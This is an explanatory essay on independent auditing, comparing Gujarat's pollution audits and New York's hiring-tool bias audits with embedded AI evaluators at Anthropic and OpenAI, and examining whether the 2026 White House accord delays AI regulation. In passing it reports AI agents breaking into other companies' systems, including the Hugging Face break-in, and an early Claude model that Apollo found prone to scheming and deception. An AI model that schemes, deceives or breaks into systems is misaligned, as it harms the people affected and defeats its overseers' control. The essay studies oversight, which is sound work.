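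In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to randomly divide 473 factories between the old audit system and a new one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor it could not replace, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of sites, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

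Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, as they probably would if they were inventing the numbers.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, that drop would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. This modest improvement came without tighter limits or higher penalties.

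Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing who picked the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial changed all three together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The factories also had a reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator could enforce a numerical limit. Without an enforceable limit, more truthful audits might have changed the reports but not what the factories did.

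### Bias audits in New York City

In July 2023, New York became the first city in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that screen applicants with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. American employment officials have long treated anything under 0.80 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly.

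For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Many of the other employers may still have complied, because the law covers a tool only if it largely replaces or substantially assists human judgment. An employer whose recruiters make the real decisions can therefore lawfully publish nothing, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

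The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 40% did, about 12% of those obeyed the law. If only 5% did, about 90% obeyed it. An employer who gets a bad result also has a reason to conclude that a human makes the final decision and that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may show better results than the unpublished ones. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public report as of early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits.

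The law was also vague about the auditors. The central question of *Auditing Work* (2024) is what makes an auditor independent. People in the new auditing business interviewed for the paper said the law left this largely to auditors and their clients.

New York State's Comptroller eventually carried out something like a back-check on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

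### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators of advanced AI worked under terms that favored the company being evaluated. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review of its August risk report, but it did not veto or redact anything.

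In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a White House accord with a provision on outside auditors. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

METR's team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment, desks and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

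Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It says evaluators can see this material and give the public their conclusions, and compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, which can punish the bank, while the evaluator METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

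The new terms were first tested within three weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the speedup, though it was very unsure about that share. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

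The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto and a great deal after it gave the veto up, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's written risk report, while METR's embedded team saw much more sensitive material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. But without the redacted evidence, nobody outside can repeat METR's analysis to check it.

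Another of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture, but Accenture's large AI deployment business gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support it.

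### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei in September by promising outside researchers "employee level" access as well. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Like METR, Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

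Their access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misbehavior. It takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

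Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This is a serious gap, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but not the public. The committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can also take disputes to it, above the managers being evaluated.

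Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

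Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, for example from the test records. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over which employee statements Apollo can publish. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

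That last right addresses the problem with New York's missing audits, where a reader who sees no audit from an employer can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Apollo's report should at least tell readers which questions it couldn't answer and why. METR's earlier pilot with four developers was weaker on this point. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which included a way to drop out silently.

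METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says it looks like contract work to him. He welcomes the program as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

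The program was in dispute within three weeks. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Such a limit could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models would act against their users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) explains. Publishing the agreed scope would probably settle who is right. Either way, Apollo was free to complain in public, which it might not have been under OpenAI's terms from June.

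| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors | Transluce and METR take no payment |
| What is in scope? | Pollutants with legal limits | The same | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, training runs and tests |
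| Who repeats the work? | Nobody, routinely | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody outside | Nobody outside |
| Who can redact or delay? | Reports go to the regulator | Reports go to the regulator | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Who can act on a bad finding? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Neither company has announced that an evaluator's finding can stop a release. The auditors in Gujarat couldn't close a factory themselves, but they reported to a regulator that could.

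### Independence without a fee

METR's funding is more independent than that of the auditors in Gujarat's old system. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free computing from AI companies.

But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access, which only the developer can grant. Suppose METR published a harsh report and Anthropic invited a more lenient evaluator the following year. METR would lose no income, but it would lose the access it needs to do its work. This is a milder version of the pressure on an auditor in Gujarat, and a policy on donations can't remove it.

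Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that presenting it as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

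The point about authority is hard to dispute. The evidence on independence is more favorable to METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also disclosed publicly how much evidence Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have done neither. Still, these criticisms are mild, and nobody knows what METR would do if an honest report might prevent a major Anthropic release.

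Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult. A public body could collect a fee from developers, assign evaluators at random, and pay a second team to repeat part of the evaluators' work with the unredacted evidence. But few organizations can assess an advanced AI model, whereas Gujarat had many certified firms that could measure soot, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three organizations. Sending the evidence to more people would also increase the risk of leaks.

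AI safety also has no equivalent of the limit on particulate matter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a developer may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

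If she is right, a back-check for AI would have to cover judgment as well as measurement, because two teams could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. That makes it more important for outsiders to see the evidence, which is the part Anthropic withheld. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

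### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before announcing its pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

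The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it information the company has forbidden them to share, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To judge which account is closer to the truth, an outsider would need to see the messages and the investigation's findings, and to know what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

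The firings could weaken audits even if they were fully justified. An engineer who isn't sure what they're allowed to disclose may tell an evaluator as little as possible. Clear written permission to answer evaluators' questions, with protection for honest mistakes, would reduce the fear of saying too much. OpenAI's new program has a protocol for discussions with employees, and Apollo's rule on formal confirmation may make it safer for them to talk, since an offhand remark can't go straight into a public report. But Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the program's conditions unacceptable.

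### What an audit has to change

An audit reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does. A developer might repair a model, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release because of a finding. It might also behave better because it expects an honest report, as the factories did. Or a government or customer might use a finding to pressure the developer.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of releasing a model with a serious flaw that its own tests missed. If an auditor finds 50% of such flaws and the company fixes 80% of the flaws it hears about, the audit lowers that chance to 12%. If the auditor sees so little that it finds 10% of such flaws, the chance falls only to 18.4%. The company can call its model independently audited in both cases.

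The audit can also make things worse if the company tests less because it expects the auditor to catch mistakes. The chance that the company misses a flaw might then rise from 20% to 35%. Even with the better auditor, the chance of a flawed release would be 21%, slightly higher than the 20% with no audit. Anthropic seems aware of this danger. When it announced the Accenture partnership, it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility."

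The clearest documented benefit so far comes from government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government teams tested the classifiers that protect the company's models against misuse. The teams found several weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one was serious enough that the company restructured the safeguard to address a whole class of similar problems.

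The partnership led to real changes, some of which probably wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic also pays the public to report flaws, so other people might have found the simpler ones eventually. But the government teams had early versions of the safeguards, unprotected versions of the models, internal documents, and national security expertise that few outsiders have. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to describe the partnership as a success but little to gain by inventing flaws in its own product. The account doesn't include a measure of how much harder misuse became.

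Like the auditors under Gujarat's new system, the government teams didn't depend on the company they were examining for their budgets. But the testing was voluntary, so Anthropic could have ended it.

According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the outside evaluator Apollo tested an early version of the model, found it unusually prone to scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. Anthropic had seen related faults in its own tests, so it's unclear how much Apollo's advice added.

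Other findings have changed only documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report that spring and expected the company to revise the public version as they had discussed. A more accurate report helps anyone who relies on it, but it does not make the model less dangerous. METR's disagreement about the early warning threshold appeared in November, too late to affect the July release of the models it concerned.

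Release dates that moved because of an outside evaluator are harder to find. The public explanations for OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and for Anthropic's training delay relied on the companies' own tests and plans. Some outside findings may have had effects that neither side disclosed. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect it against blind spots, and a company that quietly fixed one before release might never mention it.

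The evaluator could make those effects visible by keeping a simple log of each serious finding, with the date, what the company had planned to do, and what it did afterward. The company could keep the technical details secret. If OpenAI retrained a model after METR found misbehavior that OpenAI's own monitors had missed, the log entry would give METR good evidence that it had reduced risk. If a year of findings led to no recorded changes in plans, the evaluators might have found only minor problems, or OpenAI might have ignored the findings. A second team with access to the same evidence could tell which.

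## Whether voluntary pledges delay regulation or lead to it

On September 29, 2026, six technology executives signed a pledge at the White House to let outside auditors check their companies' controls on advanced AI. The same day, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have given the government access to new models before their release. The bill had very little chance of becoming law with or without the pledge, so the timing is weak evidence that the pledge replaced it.

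### The accord and the bill

President Trump called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the White House also released it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

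1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

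The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord has no penalty, deadline or enforcer, and it doesn't require companies to tell the public what their auditors find. Trump called it "morally binding". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). However, the accord states that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

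Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let in outside evaluators, so the third layer added little to their plans. It may have added more at xAI, whose risk assessment had received a D− that summer.

The bill came from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

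### Whether the accord stopped the bill

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill did not have a number yet. Senators often use this procedure to make opponents object in public, so Warner may not have expected the bill to pass.

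Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. None of these objections depends on the accord, which the White House released later that day. But Cruz may have known it was coming, so the timing doesn't rule out that it influenced him.

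A bill Cruz was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is a better test because it had more support. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators' draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and a provision overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

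Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16, the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Their next report, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, appeared at 4:43 a.m. on September 29, hours before the White House meeting. Cruz and Klobuchar had told them the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election. The accord can't have caused the breakdown, since the talks had already stalled, but the promises companies made earlier in September might have contributed to it.

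That seems unlikely, because some of the companies were asking for legislation at the same time. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei had also called for government regulation. But *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) says the industry's warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes rival proposals from three senators. John Kennedy had a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these proposals had a date for a vote.

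If a bill was unlikely to become law anyway, a pledge can't have reduced its chances by much. Suppose that, without the accord, Warner's bill had a 10% chance of passing the Senate, then a 20% chance of passing the House, and then a 25% chance of being signed by the president. Its overall chance of becoming law would have been 0.5%, so even if the accord made passage impossible, it would have lowered that chance by only half a percentage point.

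The best evidence that pledges replace regulation comes from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. After the meeting, he pushed back on calls for regulation and praised the companies' "statement of principles" and its "robust internal controls". He promised that Congress would keep deliberating but did not commit to a bill. His response fits substitution, but a Speaker who had opposed regulation all along would say the same. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already described Congress as far from agreement, with Trump opposed to regulation.

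Roll Call's account of that day doesn't mention any lawmaker who stopped supporting a bill because of the accord. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the industry's own rules might help start the process, possibly with some kind of certification. Hawley, also a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in an article published the same day. Cruz promised to keep working on a bill about catastrophic risks.

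### What happened afterward

Two days later, Warner vowed to keep pushing the bill. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats did well in the midterm elections in November.

The accord evidently did not end the demand for regulation. Members of the new Congress want to pass "heavy-handed AI regulation", as Londono (2026) calls it in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, though any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the veto threat will produce a lighter law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

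If Trump vetoed a bill to regulate AI, the accord would have a better chance of affecting the outcome. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. If 68 were ready to override and the accord persuaded two of them that the companies were already dealing with the problem, the veto would stand. The accord matters less to Trump's decision whether to veto, because he already opposed regulation before the companies signed the accord.

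Delaying a federal law would not necessarily increase risk. Cruz wants federal rules to address state laws, and the September draft would have overridden state laws. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 with something weaker, the country might be safer without the federal law. The accord could then do harm by serving as a model for a bill instead of preventing one. Congress could write the four layers into law, bar states from requiring more, and say it had regulated AI.

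### A start or a substitute

The accord's supporters mostly present it as a beginning. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei called it only "a start". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed a federal framework but said the company need not wait for legislation to address safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves some questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

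Supporters of voluntary pledges have a point that companies can act faster than legislatures. A company can hire an auditor within weeks. California's legislature received its first major bill on advanced AI in February 2024, but no such law took effect there until January 2026.

Critics think the accord leaves too much to the companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for record stock market debuts would put voluntary restraint ahead of their share price. Johnson described the principles as a statement "on behalf of the industry". The four layers do not stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

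Before the accord, Miranda Bogen, who directs a governance program at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless somebody also sets measurement standards, tells the right people about failures and makes the company fix them. The accord assigns the job of making the company fix failures to a committee of its own board.

Not every supporter regards the accord as a first step. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets his statement as declaring the work done, and describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's accidents.

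To see how much a delay matters, suppose a law would remove 40 units of risk a year, starting two years from now. A pledge removes 5 units a year until the law takes effect and adds nothing after that.

| Effect of the pledge on the law | Total change in risk |
|---|---|
| Brings it forward by three months | Falls by about 19 units |
| None | Falls by 10 units |
| Delays it by about three and a half months | About zero |
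| Delays it by a year | Rises by 25 units |

The pledge does good for the whole two years, but a delay of less than four months cancels all of it because the law is so much stronger. If the pledge removed 20 units a year, the delay would have to last two years to cancel the benefit. A pledge with weak terms can therefore do net harm even if it delays the law only slightly.

### Evidence from other industries

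Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programs reduce the demand for environmental laws. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, relatively modest voluntary efforts by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

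The result for officials is especially relevant because they are closer to the decision than voters are. It suggests that a modest pledge can protect an industry from a much tougher law, even when the people judging the pledge know the subject. But the participants were judging pollution programs in an experiment. Senators in September 2026 were also hearing from party leaders, lobbyists and worried voters, and reading about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems.

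The finding about participation also suggests that the accord should have a weaker effect than an industry-wide pledge, because every company that stays out gives lawmakers a reason to regulate. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 White House pledge but were not among the six signatories in 2026, and no Chinese developer signed.

An experiment on the accord could follow the same design. Researchers would tell everybody about the summer's accidents, tell a random half about the accord, and ask both groups whether they support Warner's bill. A third group could read about the accord and also learn that it has no penalties. If hearing about the accord lowered support, but not among people who knew it had no penalties, the accord would be reducing demand for a law mainly because people overestimated it.

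Some evidence suggests that other small measures can reduce support for stronger ones. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose to enroll households in green energy by default. Telling them how little the default would achieve helped to remove the effect. Describing a pledge's terms accurately may therefore be a fairly easy way to make people less likely to treat it as a substitute for regulation.

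Economists have also argued that replacing a law with a voluntary measure can be good for everyone. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that campaigning for a law is costly. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but getting it passed would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily do something worth 6, the public is as well off as it would have been with the law and has no reason to campaign, while the companies avoid a stricter rule.

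This works only if people can tell what the voluntary measure is worth. If it seems to be worth 6 but is really worth 1, the public has given up a net gain of 6 to get 1. Over-crediting a pledge can therefore turn a fair bargain into a bad one. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their toxic emissions more where membership in conservation groups had grown, which the study treated as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. By that logic, the prospect of a Democratic Congress may have helped produce the accord, and the companies might do less to keep it if the threat of a law disappeared.

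### The argument of "Anti-Regulatory AI"

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also influence the law through their safety techniques. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change the laws that governments will make.

Yew and Judge give encryption as one example of avoidance. A messaging company that can't read its customers' messages has nothing to hand over when investigators ask for them, so it saves money on compliance. The customers may still get real privacy. Yew and Judge argue only that these techniques can also serve the company's legal interests, not that they fail to protect people.

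They put AI evaluations in the second category. Companies describe the science of testing models as immature, which makes detailed laws seem premature. Voluntary "if-then" commitments, like those in safety frameworks, then look like the sensible option. Governments also come to rely on the companies as technical authorities, because the companies know the most about the tests.

Yew and Judge give examples of companies making the first part of this argument. In 2023, OpenAI urged the government to help develop the "nascent" practice of evaluating risks and capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic wrote in response to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, that the immaturity of evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

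These statements show what the companies wanted, but not whether they got it because of their voluntary work. The argument may also have been correct, even if it benefited the companies. Testing was immature in 2024, and evaluators still lacked settled methods two years later.

Later events in California partly fit the theory. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. He did not cite company pledges as the reason. A year later, he signed SB 53, which lets each developer write its own framework and does not require an audit.

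If voluntary frameworks influenced this outcome, they probably led to a weaker law rather than no law. Two years after the veto, the accord offered voluntary outside audits. Under SB 1047, developers would already have had to pay for such audits, so the third layer would have added little.

### How frameworks became legal duties

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, protect model weights and respond to incidents. If they change the framework in an important way, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

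They also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Hugging Face break-in showed why this reporting on internal use is important. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The EU's AI Act sets somewhat different duties, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers that sign it write a safety and security framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and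 in most cases have outsiders evaluate their models.

Companies must obey the law whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show it in some other way. Signatories don't have to publish their full frameworks. Mistral signed the code, so it may have given the Commission a framework even though it had published none by June 2026.

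| | The accord | Warner's bill | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan or framework | Not required | Required | Required and public | Required by the code |
| Government access before release | None | At least 45 days before | None | No fixed period |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
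| Enforcer | Nobody | AI Safety Board | California's attorney general | European Commission |

Warner's bill allowed more time for reporting incidents than the California law already in force. It mainly added early access for the government and a board that could write its own standards.

The penalties differ even more. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

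Private lawsuits may add some pressure. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

### What a pledge adds once there is a law

Suppose a large developer promises investors in 2027 that it will publish a framework, report serious incidents to the government and hire an outside auditor. California's SB 53 already requires the first two, so only the audit can earn credit under the regulatory surplus rule. A smaller developer that SB 53 doesn't cover could still earn credit for all three.

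SB 53 makes some voluntary pledges enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but many of the promises they put in it are still voluntary. If a company includes a promise to pause training at a certain level of danger, that promise goes beyond the legal minimum and is also enforceable, so it can add more than the same promise in a press release.

It also exposes the company to fines, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. OpenAI already keeps its instruction to halt development in a separate document. A law like this can make promises more reliable while making companies less willing to promise much. The company can also withdraw the promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

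The surplus rule might give companies a reason to resist regulation, a concern Salzman and Weisbach raised about carbon credits. A developer that uses audits to look more careful than its rivals loses that advantage once the law requires everyone to have them. But companies that already pay for audits may want the law to make their rivals pay too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act in the same month that it promised to let evaluators in.

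### How much credit the pledges deserve for the laws

A pledge that no longer adds anything directly may still deserve credit if it helped bring about the law that replaced it. The best evidence is in the findings of SB 53, where the legislature noted that major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks as a best practice. It also found that not all of them were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

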